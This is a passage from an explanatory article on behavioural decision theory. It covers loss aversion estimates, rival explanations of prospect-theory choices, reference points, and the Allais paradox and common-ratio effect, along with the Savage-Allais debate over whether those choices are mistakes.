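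Probability weighting could also produce the reversal without any curvature. With a straight value function, the gamble in the gain problem would be worth 421, against 500 for the sure gain, and the gamble in the loss problem would be less bad than the sure loss. At the 1992 estimates, weighting contributes more than curvature in the gain problem and about as much in the loss problem. We can't distinguish these causes from the two choices alone, but both depend on counting outcomes from 1,000 in the gain problem and from 2,000 in the loss problem.

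Loss aversion matters when a single option includes both gains and losses. In a 1992 study, the median student would accept a coin toss that risked 100 dollars only if they could win at least 202.

### Does the value function express what people want?

The value function stays the same throughout the 1979 problems. If people care about gains and losses for their own sake, both choices follow from the same values. If they care only about the money they end up with, the function describes a distortion of their values. Kahneman and Tversky reported evidence for the second interpretation in 1984, when they asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. As prospect theory predicts, most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the gamble on the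 loss.

Together, the chosen options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3% of people chose that combination. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one, so it is hard to see the majority's original choices as an expression of what they wanted.

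Kahneman and Tversky found that people who had given conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem were usually puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### How large is loss aversion?

Researchers disagree about the size of loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. The estimate of 2.25 came from only 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

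*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) compares this figure with two much lower ones. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart obtained 1.31 from 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues in 2025 and, for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, obtained only 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

Much of the disagreement is about how researchers measure loss aversion. In a common method, people accept or reject each of a list of coin tosses with a fixed gain and steadily larger losses, such as a gain of 100 dollars against a loss of 10, 25, 50 or 100. Someone who rejects them all appears to have a loss aversion score (λ) of at least 10, while the lowest possible score is 0. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that a person who answered such a list at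 random would have an average score of 3.47, so careless answers look like strong loss aversion.

Other features of the list may also make people appear loss averse. When the losses rise in order, some people may treat the list as a multiple-choice test and look for the single best bargain. Rejecting a bet also keeps things as they are, so a preference for the status quo can look like a dislike of losses. Walasek and Stewart found that people appeared loss averse when gains went up to 40 dollars and losses only to 20, but not when both had the same range.

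Zeif and Yechiam tested these explanations experimentally. When the gain was 6 dollars and the losses ranged from 2 to 7, the average λ was 1.59 if the losses rose in order and 1.32 if their order was random. Only 22.8% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing 6 dollars. The next experiment used losses from 4 to 8, centred on the gain, in random order. This time 50.7% accepted the same bet, and the average λ was 0.92. Asking people to choose between the bet and getting zero, instead of accepting or rejecting the bet, also reduced λ, from 1.00 to 0.84.

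Across five such experiments with 2,001 people, there was no loss aversion for small amounts. It was weak for average losses of 40 dollars (λ = 1.16) and clearer for amounts such as 100 dollars (λ = 1.54). The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis found that few features of a study's design were strongly related to its estimate, but the studies it compared differed in many ways at once. Zeif and Yechiam randomly assigned people to the different orders and wordings, so their results are stronger evidence that the method of measurement matters for small hypothetical bets.

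The size of the bets also matters in theory. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that ordinary expected utility cannot plausibly explain caution about small bets. If an agent turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount, however large. Loss aversion was an attractive explanation because a bend in the curve at the reference point can make people reject small bets without making them absurdly cautious about large ones. If most people accept small bets when the choices are balanced, there is less to explain, but a λ of 1.54 for 100 dollars is still too high to come from the curvature of a typical person's utility for wealth.

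### Choosing by gist

Several rival theories, including fuzzy-trace theory, explain the 1979 choices without a curved value function. In fuzzy-trace theory, as Mar and Liu (2022) describe it in *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling*, people start with the simplest gist of a problem and make more precise comparisons only if the gist doesn't settle the choice. In the 1979 problems, the gist is a choice between winning some money and winning some or none, or between losing some money and losing some or none. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore take the sure gain and gamble on the loss.

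The main experimental support is Kühberger and Tanner's finding that leaving out part of the gamble's description can remove the framing effect. Valerie Reyna and colleagues tested another prediction in 2014. They reasoned that people rely more on gist as they gain experience, and found that American intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students. That result is hard to explain if framing effects come only from a lack of skill or attention.

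In fuzzy-trace theory, the wording doesn't change what people value. They prefer more money to less whether the options are described as gains or losses, but they ignore numerical information that could change their decision.

### Noisy and efficient coding

Another possibility is that people perceive the numbers imprecisely. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) assumes that the brain represents amounts of money with random error, much as it does distances or numbers of dots. An observer that knows its impressions are unreliable should adjust them towards the amounts it usually encounters. This makes large amounts seem smaller and small amounts larger, so the ratio between two amounts tends to seem smaller than it is.

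Suppose that, after this adjustment, the agent typically perceives a true ratio of R as R^k, where k is below 1. The prize in the 1979 gain problem is twice the sure amount, so with k = 0.8 it seems only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large. An even chance of it then seems worth 0.87 times the sure amount, and an agent that maximises expected money will usually take the sure gain. In the loss problem, the gamble likewise seems to cost only 0.87 times as much as the sure loss, so the agent will usually gamble. The calculation is almost the same as in prospect theory with an exponent of 0.8, but here the agent's utility is linear and all the curvature comes from perception.

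Khaw and colleagues tested this idea by repeatedly offering people a choice between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. People sometimes chose differently when they saw the same amounts again, and how often they gambled depended mainly on the ratio between the amounts. Both results fit the model, but a curved value function with random error could also explain them, so they do not rule out prospect theory.

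If the brain has limited precision, it should use most of it on the amounts that occur most often. Frydman and Jin (2022) tested this in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* by varying the range of amounts that people saw. When the range was narrow, people's choices were more sensitive to differences between the same amounts. A value function that stays the same in every context would not predict this.

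Noisy coding and fuzzy-trace theory still need a reference point to explain the 1979 result. If people compared final amounts, a sure 1,500 against a gamble between 1,000 and 2,000, neither theory would predict a difference between the problems. Both theories replace the curved value function but keep the assumption that people judge outcomes as changes in wealth.

### Complexity without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether similar patterns would appear without risk. In the risky tasks, people valued sets of 100 boxes containing different amounts of money, knowing they would be paid the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless tasks, they valued the same sets but received the average amount for certain. For example, if 10 boxes contain $25 each and the other 90 are empty, the riskless set is worth exactly $2.50, and a person's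 attitude to risk should not change that answer.

People nevertheless overvalued riskless sets of boxes when few were full and undervalued them when many were, as if they were weighting probabilities. They also appeared loss averse in tasks where they could not lose anything. Those who showed these patterns strongly in the riskless tasks tended to do so in the risky ones too. Oprea concluded that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects the difficulty of combining many numbers. On this account, people's values are intact, but they make arithmetic mistakes or use shortcuts to avoid the arithmetic.

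This conclusion depends on whether people understood that the riskless tasks paid the average. In a 2025 comment on the experiment, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues pointed out that most participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the typical valuation of the riskless sets was close to the correct one, but the usual patterns remained in the risky tasks. Some participants may have treated the riskless sets as lotteries. The experiment therefore shows that confusion can produce the patterns prospect theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence that complexity explains the choices of people who understand the task.

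### Preferences that form during the choice

Query theory gives people's existing values a smaller role. Composto, Duncan and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, present it as an account of how attention and memory produce the patterns that prospect theory describes. People deciding between options search their memory for reasons to choose each one in turn. The reasons they recall first make later ones harder to recall, so a description can affect the choice by changing where the search begins. For example, the words "lose 500" might lead someone to think first about how to avoid the loss, and only later about the danger of losing more. If people form their preferences this way, they may not have a complete set of values for the wording to distort.

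### What sets the reference point?

Prospect theory describes how people choose once they have a reference point, but it doesn't specify how to find that point. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that no formal theory of framing was available. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can explain almost any pair of choices.

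The reversal in the 1979 problems occurs only if people treat the imaginary payment as already theirs. If they had counted from the wealth they had before the experiment, every outcome would have been a gain. With the 1992 parameters, the sure 1,500 would have had a value of 623.7 and the gamble 590.8, so people would have chosen the sure option in both problems.

The usual reference point is a person's current situation, but Kahneman and Tversky discussed exceptions in 1979. People experience an unexpected deduction from their pay as a loss, even though they still have more money than the day before. Someone who has just lost 2,000 may also still judge outcomes against their earlier wealth. If they are now offered 1,000 for certain or an even chance of 2,000, they may see a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even. They may then take a gamble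 that they would have refused before the loss.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general rule in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). In their model, the reference point is what the person recently expected to receive. If c is the actual outcome and r the expected one, the person's total utility is:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here m is ordinary utility, which doesn't depend on expectations. The function μ, which is like prospect theory's v, adds a benefit for doing better than expected and a larger penalty for doing worse. If the person expected a lottery, they compare the actual outcome with each outcome they might have received, weighting each comparison by the probability of that possible outcome. Expectations must also be realistic, so a person who knows how they will choose takes that choice into account.

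The rule makes a different prediction about the 1979 problems if people's expectations include the coming choice. Suppose they expect to end up with 1,500 in both problems. The sure option is then neither a gain nor a loss, while the gamble could bring a gain or a loss of 500. Using only the 1992 value function and weights, the gamble has a value of −142.5, mainly because of loss aversion, compared with 0 for the sure option. People would therefore choose the sure option in both problems. To explain the actual reversal, the expectations must include the initial payment but not the choice that follows it.

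In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler and colleagues tested whether expectations set the reference point. They paid people to count the zeros in tables of numbers and let them choose when to stop. A coin toss then decided whether each person received their accumulated earnings or a fixed payment, which was 3 euros for some people and 7 for others. The fixed payment does not change the reward for further work, so in standard theory it should make little difference to when people stop. But a loss-averse person who expects either amount will want to keep the two close together to limit disappointment. People with the higher fixed payment worked longer, and many people stopped when their earnings exactly matched their fixed payment. A 2016 replication did not find a statistically significant difference, so the evidence that expectations set the reference point is still uncertain.

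## What is the Allais paradox, and why can no utility function reproduce it?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices that many people make but no maximiser of expected utility would make, whatever its utilities. The French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory. Unlike the experiments on gains and losses, in which people respond differently to the same options described in different words, Allais's problem presents different options in each choice, and people's two answers are inconsistent under expected utility theory.

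### Allais's two choices

| Choice | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 100 million francs for certain | B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | C: 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | D: 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A and D, a combination called the Allais pattern. A is certain to make them rich, and a chance of 500 million may not seem worth even a 1% risk of getting nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize five times as large. The reverse combination, B and C, also conflicts with expected utility, but far fewer people choose it when they face Allais's own lotteries.

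Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with much smaller prizes. Of 72 participants, 59 preferred a sure 2,400 Israeli pounds to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, only 12 preferred the safer one. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, calculate from these totals that at most 35% of the participants could have made choices consistent with expected utility theory.

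### Why risk aversion doesn't help

Let u(0), u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs. They can be any numbers at all. If an agent prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

If the same agent prefers D to C, then

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0)

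Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100)

This is the second inequality with its direction reversed, so no utilities can satisfy both. The proof assumes that winning nothing is the same outcome in every lottery where it can happen, and some philosophers dispute that assumption.

A very cautious utility function could explain the choice of A, but an agent with that function would also have to choose C. The table shows this for several agents, on a scale where winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 100 million has utility 1.

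| Utility of 500 million | Advantage of A over B | Advantage of C over D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (linear in money) | −0.39 | −0.39 | B and D |
| 2.24 (square root of money) | −0.11 | −0.11 | B and D |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0 | Ties |
| 1.05 (the extra 400 million adds very little) | 0.005 | 0.005 | A and C |

Bending the utility curve more sharply increases the safer lottery's advantage by the same amount in both choices, so an agent cautious enough to take A will also take C.

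### The sure-thing principle

The American statistician Leonard Savage used a draw from 100 numbered tickets to show where the conflict lies. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 are the shared 89%. In the first choice they pay 100 million whether you choose A or B, and in the second they pay nothing whether you choose C or D. Without the last column, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D.

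Savage's sure-thing principle requires an agent to ignore that column. If two options have the same outcome in some states of the world, the preference between them should depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. So anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

The same conclusion follows from applying the independence axiom to mixtures of lotteries. On tickets 1 to 11, the choice is between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. In each of Allais's two choices, one option gives an 11% chance of the first prospect, and the other gives an 11% chance of the second. The remaining 89% is the same for both options, so by independence the agent's ranking of the two prospects should determine both choices.

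In the version with numbered tickets, C and D win on the same tickets, a detail Allais left open. This makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, because it considers only the probability of each prize.

### The common-ratio effect

In Allais's second example, which has no shared part, someone may prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. Both chances of winning fall by the same factor, 100, so economists call the change in preference the common-ratio effect.

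The best-known version is Kahneman and Tversky's from 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds.

| Choice | Safer lottery | Chose it | Riskier lottery | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the majority's first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so an expected utility maximiser that chose the sure 3,000 would also choose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000.

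### Different lotteries, not different descriptions

Unlike the two versions of the disease problem, Allais's two choices offer different lotteries. C has an 89% chance of paying nothing, while A always pays, so a person who treats the two choices differently is responding to a real difference. The Allais pattern therefore violates independence but not description invariance.

A single rule applied to finished lotteries can produce such choices. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, with the median parameters, a gain of 4,000 has about 1.29 times the value of a gain of 3,000, so the riskier lottery is better whenever its decision weight is more than 0.78 times that of the safer one. In Kahneman and Tversky's first choice, the 80% chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.61 and the certain 3,000 has a weight of 1. The ratio is below 0.78, so the sure 3,000 is better. In the second choice, the 20%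 chance of 4,000 has a weight of 0.26 and the 25% chance of 3,000 has a weight of 0.29. The ratio is now about 0.90, so the riskier lottery is better, even though the ratio of the true probabilities is 0.8 in both choices.

Every outcome here is zero or a gain from the same reference point, so neither loss aversion nor a shifting reference point causes the reversal. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can also produce the Allais pattern.

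### Where presentation comes back in

People do not always work out the overall chance of each prize, so presenting the same lottery differently can create or remove the pattern. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 141 people about a two-stage game similar to their later one for 30 or 45 dollars. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage without a prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they had to choose between these before the game began. Seventy-eight percent chose the sure 3,000.

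Multiplying the probabilities across the stages gives a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. These are the lotteries in the second common-ratio choice above, where only 35% of participants took the chance of 3,000.

The two-stage game helps locate the inconsistency. When the problem showed a 75% chance of nothing as a separate stage, people chose almost as they did without it (78% against 80%), as independence recommends. The change from 78% to 35% when that stage was folded into the probabilities is a framing effect, because the chances of each prize are the same in both descriptions.

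People's choices in Allais's original problem also depend on how the lotteries are presented. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko's *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* lists the results of John Conlisk's experiment, published in 1989. Among 236 people who read plain probabilities, 43.6% showed the Allais pattern and 6.8% the reverse. When Conlisk presented the lotteries in three steps to another 212 people, only 10.8% showed the Allais pattern and 17.0% the reverse. Paul Carlin found the Allais pattern in 41.5% of people who read probabilities and 14.1% of those who read frequencies.

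A table like Savage's might also help people see the shared part. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues gave people six related choices with small real prizes. Of the 32 who saw the options in tables, 56% chose consistently with expected utility throughout, compared with 38% of the 29 who read them in prose. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

### How often does the pattern appear?

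The Allais pattern depends heavily on the numbers an experimenter picks, despite its reputation as one of the most reliable findings about risky choice. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, summarise their published re-analysis of 81 Allais experiment designs from 29 articles. The usual pattern predominated in 38 designs and the reverse in 16. The other 27 showed no systematic violation in either direction.

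People show the Allais pattern much more often when the prizes are large. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put Allais's choices to a representative sample of the Dutch population. With imaginary prizes in the millions, 33.9% showed the pattern. The figure was 15.4% for small imaginary prizes and 18.5% for small real ones, so in this experiment it mattered little whether the money was real. Only 5 of 74 students in a laboratory showed the pattern with small real prizes.

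The Allais pattern is also more frequent when the middle prize is close to the highest one, as with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. In the re-analysis by Blavatskyy and colleagues, raising the ratio of the middle prize to the highest by 0.1 made the pattern about 2 percentage points more likely.

The pattern tends to reverse when an experimenter splits the probability taken from the middle prize evenly between the highest prize and winning nothing. In Allais's problem, moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize and gives 10 to the highest prize and 1 to winning nothing. The second choice is then between chances of 11% and 10%, which look so alike that people may compare only the prizes. If instead 50 points leave the middle prize, with 25 going to the highest prize and 25 to winning nothing, the second choice is between a 50% chance of the middle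 prize and a 25% chance of the highest, and those chances are easy to tell apart. In a 2013 experiment by Blavatskyy with an even split, 44.3% of 70 people showed the reverse pattern and 4.3% the usual one.

The common-ratio effect is somewhat more dependable. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 143 designs from 39 articles and found the usual effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. The effect was about 5 percentage points more likely for each 0.1 reduction in the common ratio, and about 21 points more likely when the probabilities were stated plainly than when the gamble was described in stages. The experiments often differed in several ways at once, but Kahneman and Tversky also found a smaller effect with staged descriptions when they tested this directly.

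### Certainty or the fear of getting nothing?

The usual explanation of both effects is that certainty has a special appeal. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues point out that the certain option in these problems is also the only one that cannot leave a person with nothing. To separate the two explanations, they had participants compare an 11% chance of 8 dollars with a 10% chance of 10 dollars, and varied the amount that both options paid in the shared 89% of cases, using 0, 5, 8, 10, 16 and 20 dollars.

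The safer option is certain only when the shared amount is 8 dollars. A person attracted to certainty should therefore choose it in that case and take the riskier option in the other five cases. A person who wants to avoid getting nothing should take the riskier option only when the shared amount is zero, because both options can then pay nothing. Of 96 participants, 13 followed the second pattern exactly and none followed the first. Half chose consistently with expected utility.

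In a version with Allais's original prizes and one extra pair of lotteries, 20% of 153 people chose as an aversion to zero predicts, and 7% chose as an attraction to certainty predicts. In the experiments with small prizes, replacing the zero prize with one dollar reduced the share of people showing the zero-aversion pattern from 14% to 3%. In a common-ratio problem, 13% of 198 people showed the usual effect and 7% showed the reverse, but when the minimum prize was one dollar, 11% showed each.

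An aversion to winning nothing cannot explain every case. The same 198 people also faced Allais-type choices with a minimum prize of 1 dollar, and the usual pattern was still more common than the reverse (24% against 16%). About 19% of them made a pair of choices that no one who prefers more money to less should make, so careless answers may account for much of that pattern.

An expected utility maximiser also cannot express this aversion by giving a very low utility to winning nothing. The proof above holds for any value of u(0), and lowering it makes A and C more attractive relative to their alternatives by the same amount. In the zero effect, people respond to whether they can avoid getting nothing, which depends on the whole lottery.

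### How random error can imitate the effect

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Graham Loomes warned in 2005 that this inconsistency could produce a common-ratio effect even in people whose underlying preferences fit expected utility.

Suppose that an agent gives a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to 3,000 and 1.15 to 4,000. A sure 3,000 is better than an 80% chance of 4,000 by 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. If both chances are divided by four, a 25% chance of 3,000 is still better than a 20% chance of 4,000, but only by 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02. Suppose also that each comparison includes a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The agent will choose the safer option 84% of the time in the first problem but only 60% of the time in the second, because a smaller error can reverse the second comparison. If the errors are independent,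 the agent will show the common-ratio pattern (safer first, riskier second) 34% of the time and the reverse 10% of the time.

This explanation doesn't carry over directly to Allais's main problem, because there the safer lottery has the same advantage in both choices, so errors of the same size would affect both equally. Errors could produce the Allais pattern only if they were larger in one choice than in the other.

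### Asking for valuations

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* by asking people for amounts of money. For example, a person might first state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected utility maximiser should give the same amount both times, while someone with a true common-ratio preference should give a higher amount the second time. If errors raise and lower the answers equally, they should not favour either result. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference.

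Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that errors can distort valuations as well. For an agent with a square-root utility function, an 80% chance of 100 dollars has an expected utility of 8, so it is worth 64 dollars for certain. If an error of +1 or −1 in utility is equally likely, the agent will answer either 81 or 49 dollars, an average of 65. Suppose all the chances are then cut to a quarter, so that the agent must name the prize that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 100 dollars. The same error now matters four times as much, and the agent will answer either 144 or 16 dollars, an average of 80. The averages differ even though the agent's underlying preferences fit expected utility.

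Errors of this kind would make a common-ratio effect easier to find, so they can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with other errors the averages can differ in either direction and by almost any amount. Counting how many people give a higher second answer avoids the problem in this example, but it can also mislead if a person's two errors are related.

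They recommend returning to choices with a stricter test: a majority must choose the safer lottery in one problem and the riskier lottery in the other, so a mere difference between the two shares is not enough. Errors like those in the example above can pull an 84% majority down towards 50%, but not below it. By this test, 41% of the 143 designs showed a common-ratio effect and 7% the reverse. Kahneman and Tversky's original result, with 80% and then 35% choosing the safer lottery, passes easily.

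The stricter test still assumes that people broadly share the same preferences. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer lottery in both problems and one third prefer the riskier one. If those who prefer the safer lottery always choose it in the first problem but guess in the second, and the others never make mistakes, the share choosing the safer lottery will fall from two thirds to one third. Most people will then choose the riskier lottery in the second problem, even though everyone's preferences fit expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test which allows for such errors would almost never detect a real effect. In their simulations of an agent that followed prospect theory, such a test detected the effect in 3 of 10,000 cases, compared with 9,727 for the majority test.

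In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the majority test found the common-ratio effect in 10% of cases and its reverse in another 10%. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from which problems experimenters use. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a prospect-theory agent would choose in 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent showed the common-ratio effect in only 383, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the riskier lottery's expected value. An experimenter who picks numbers at random will mostly ask questions in which one option is too attractive for the effect to appear.

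Choices and valuations may also measure different things. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) compared the two for the same people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. When one option was a sure amount and the other had two possible outcomes, people tended to be more cautious in choices than in valuations. They found no systematic difference when both options were risky and had two outcomes. A common-ratio problem includes one comparison of each kind. Extra caution in only the first would make the common-ratio effect stronger in choices than in valuations, which fits the conflicting results.

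### Response times and a wider range of problems

Another way to separate preferences from errors is to ask the same question many times and record how long each answer takes, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, each 11 times, and paid them for one choice drawn at random. They inferred a preference for one lottery only if, for any time limit, the student had chosen it within that limit at least as often as the other. When this condition holds, any model in a broad class that fits the data must give that lottery a higher utility, whatever the distribution of errors.

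The condition identified a preference in almost 90% of cases. The common-ratio effect and the Allais pattern appeared often among these inferred preferences, so error alone could not have produced them. The method shows that the effects exist in some people, at least with problems close to the classic ones, but it gives only a lower limit on how common they are.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested a much wider range with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. Three choices are enough to test both effects:

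- 27 dollars for certain, or a 90% chance of 35 dollars
- 27 dollars for certain, or a 9% chance of 35 dollars and a 90% chance of 27 dollars
- a 10% chance of 27 dollars, or a 9% chance of 35 dollars

The first and third form a common-ratio problem, and the second and third form an Allais problem. The researchers relied mainly on valuations, but average choices followed the same pattern. Near the classic numbers, both effects appeared in the usual direction. Across much of the remaining range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais pattern was clearly reversed. People also liked a mixture of the sure amount and the riskier lottery more than expected utility allows.

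These results qualify the team's earlier finding of no systematic common-ratio preference. They also conflict with standard forms of prospect theory, which predict both effects in the usual direction throughout. Preferences varied widely between individuals. The most common combination (a common-ratio effect, a reversed Allais pattern and a liking for mixtures) accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations came from real differences in preferences and the rest from noise.

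## Are Allais choices mistakes?

Savage made the Allais choices himself, concluded that they were an error and changed one of them. Allais held that a rational person could make both and stand by them. When experimenters ask people to think again, some side with Savage and others with Allais. Philosophers have developed a rule by which an agent with fixed utilities makes the Allais choices, but they disagree about whether following it is rational.

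### Savage and Allais in Paris

The dispute began in May 1952, when France's national research centre held a conference on risk in Paris. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reconstructs the debate from the proceedings, where the paradox never appears. Allais apparently put one or more choice problems to Savage in conversation outside the sessions, and Savage's answers conflicted with expected utility.

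The two sides disagreed mainly about how people should choose. The economist Paul Samuelson, who defended expected utility, told the conference that the theory explained little about how people behave. Evidence that people violate it would therefore have surprised few participants. Allais wanted to show that even a rational person could violate it.

Morlat, another French participant, gave an example during the sessions that involved a risk of death. One option carries a 1% risk of the guillotine and otherwise pays 1,000 or 2,000 francs. The other carries a 2% risk but includes a 50% chance of a million francs. Many of the people Morlat asked took the smaller risk. When the risks of death were 49% and 50%, they took the chance of a million. The extra risk is one percentage point in both cases, and expected utility requires the same choice in both. None of the options is certain, so the appeal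 of certainty cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Allais's paradox*, a passage from his 1954 book, Savage admits that introspection makes the sure-thing principle look unsatisfactory as a standard of rationality. But after laying out the two choices in a table of numbered tickets, he concluded that they were the same in every respect that mattered. He still wanted the certain prize in the first choice, so he changed his second choice to the 11% chance of the smaller prize.

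The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of the tickets. Allais had specified only probabilities, so the 10% chance of 500 million could also fall on tickets 91 to 100. The two choices would then no longer match once the shared tickets were removed. Savage's argument therefore also needs the premise that only the probability of each prize matters, not which tickets win it. Allais could hardly reject that premise, since he stated his problem in probabilities alone.

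Allais thought that rationality under risk required only three things. A person must have consistently ordered preferences, use objective probabilities where these exist, and prefer one lottery to another if it gives a better chance of winning at least some amount and no worse a chance of winning at least any other amount. The Allais choices meet all three conditions. Expected utility theory requires more, and Allais thought its defenders had not justified the extra requirement.

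Allais also gave reasons for the choices. A prudent person may value the certainty of the first option, and may reasonably be bolder when nothing on offer is certain. Chances can also complement one another. The value of 11 chances in 100 of winning 100 million depends on whether the other 89 also win 100 million or win nothing. This contradicts the main argument for independence, that prizes which cannot occur together cannot affect each other's value. Mongin concludes that such reasons can defend the Allais choices against the charge of inconsistency, but don't show that a rational person has to make them.

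Allais proposed an "experimental definition" of rationality, based on observing the choices of people regarded as having good judgement. He sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and reported in 1979 that 46% of the answers to the paradox conflicted with expected utility. He had chosen many of the respondents for their expertise, and critics mocked the assumption that reputations and examination results identify rational people.

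### What people do when they think again

A better test is to let people reconsider their choices after hearing the arguments. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives an investment version of the problem, and about 40% made the Allais choices. The executives also read an argument for each side and said which was more logical. Buchak (2017) reports in *Replies to Commentators* that 80% picked the argument for the Allais choices in one version of the experiment and 50% in another. More people therefore accepted Allais's reasoning than had acted on it. In interviews afterwards, the executives moved towards Savage's principle, but they may have taken the interviewer's explanations as advice.

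In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Each of their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Those who had followed the sure-thing principle read a defence of the Allais choices, and those who had broken it read a defence of the principle. In the final round, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. But when another 39 people rated the same arguments before choosing, they tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then chose in line with expected utility. Both groups were small, and the money was imaginary.

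Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck's 2022 experiment seems to support Savage. They described the sure-thing principle to subjects as a general rule and asked whether they wanted their choices to follow it. Of the subjects, 83% did, but 75% of those people then broke the rule in their own choices. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and the other half did neither. Subjects were much less keen to adopt control rules that lacked the principle's appeal, so they weren't just accepting whatever the experimenters proposed.

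Researchers at the University of Osnabrück repeated Slovic and Tversky's first test with 147 people, paying each for one decision drawn at random. The table shows how the subjects chose before and after reading an argument against their first choices.

| First choices | Argument they read | Then followed the principle | Then broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
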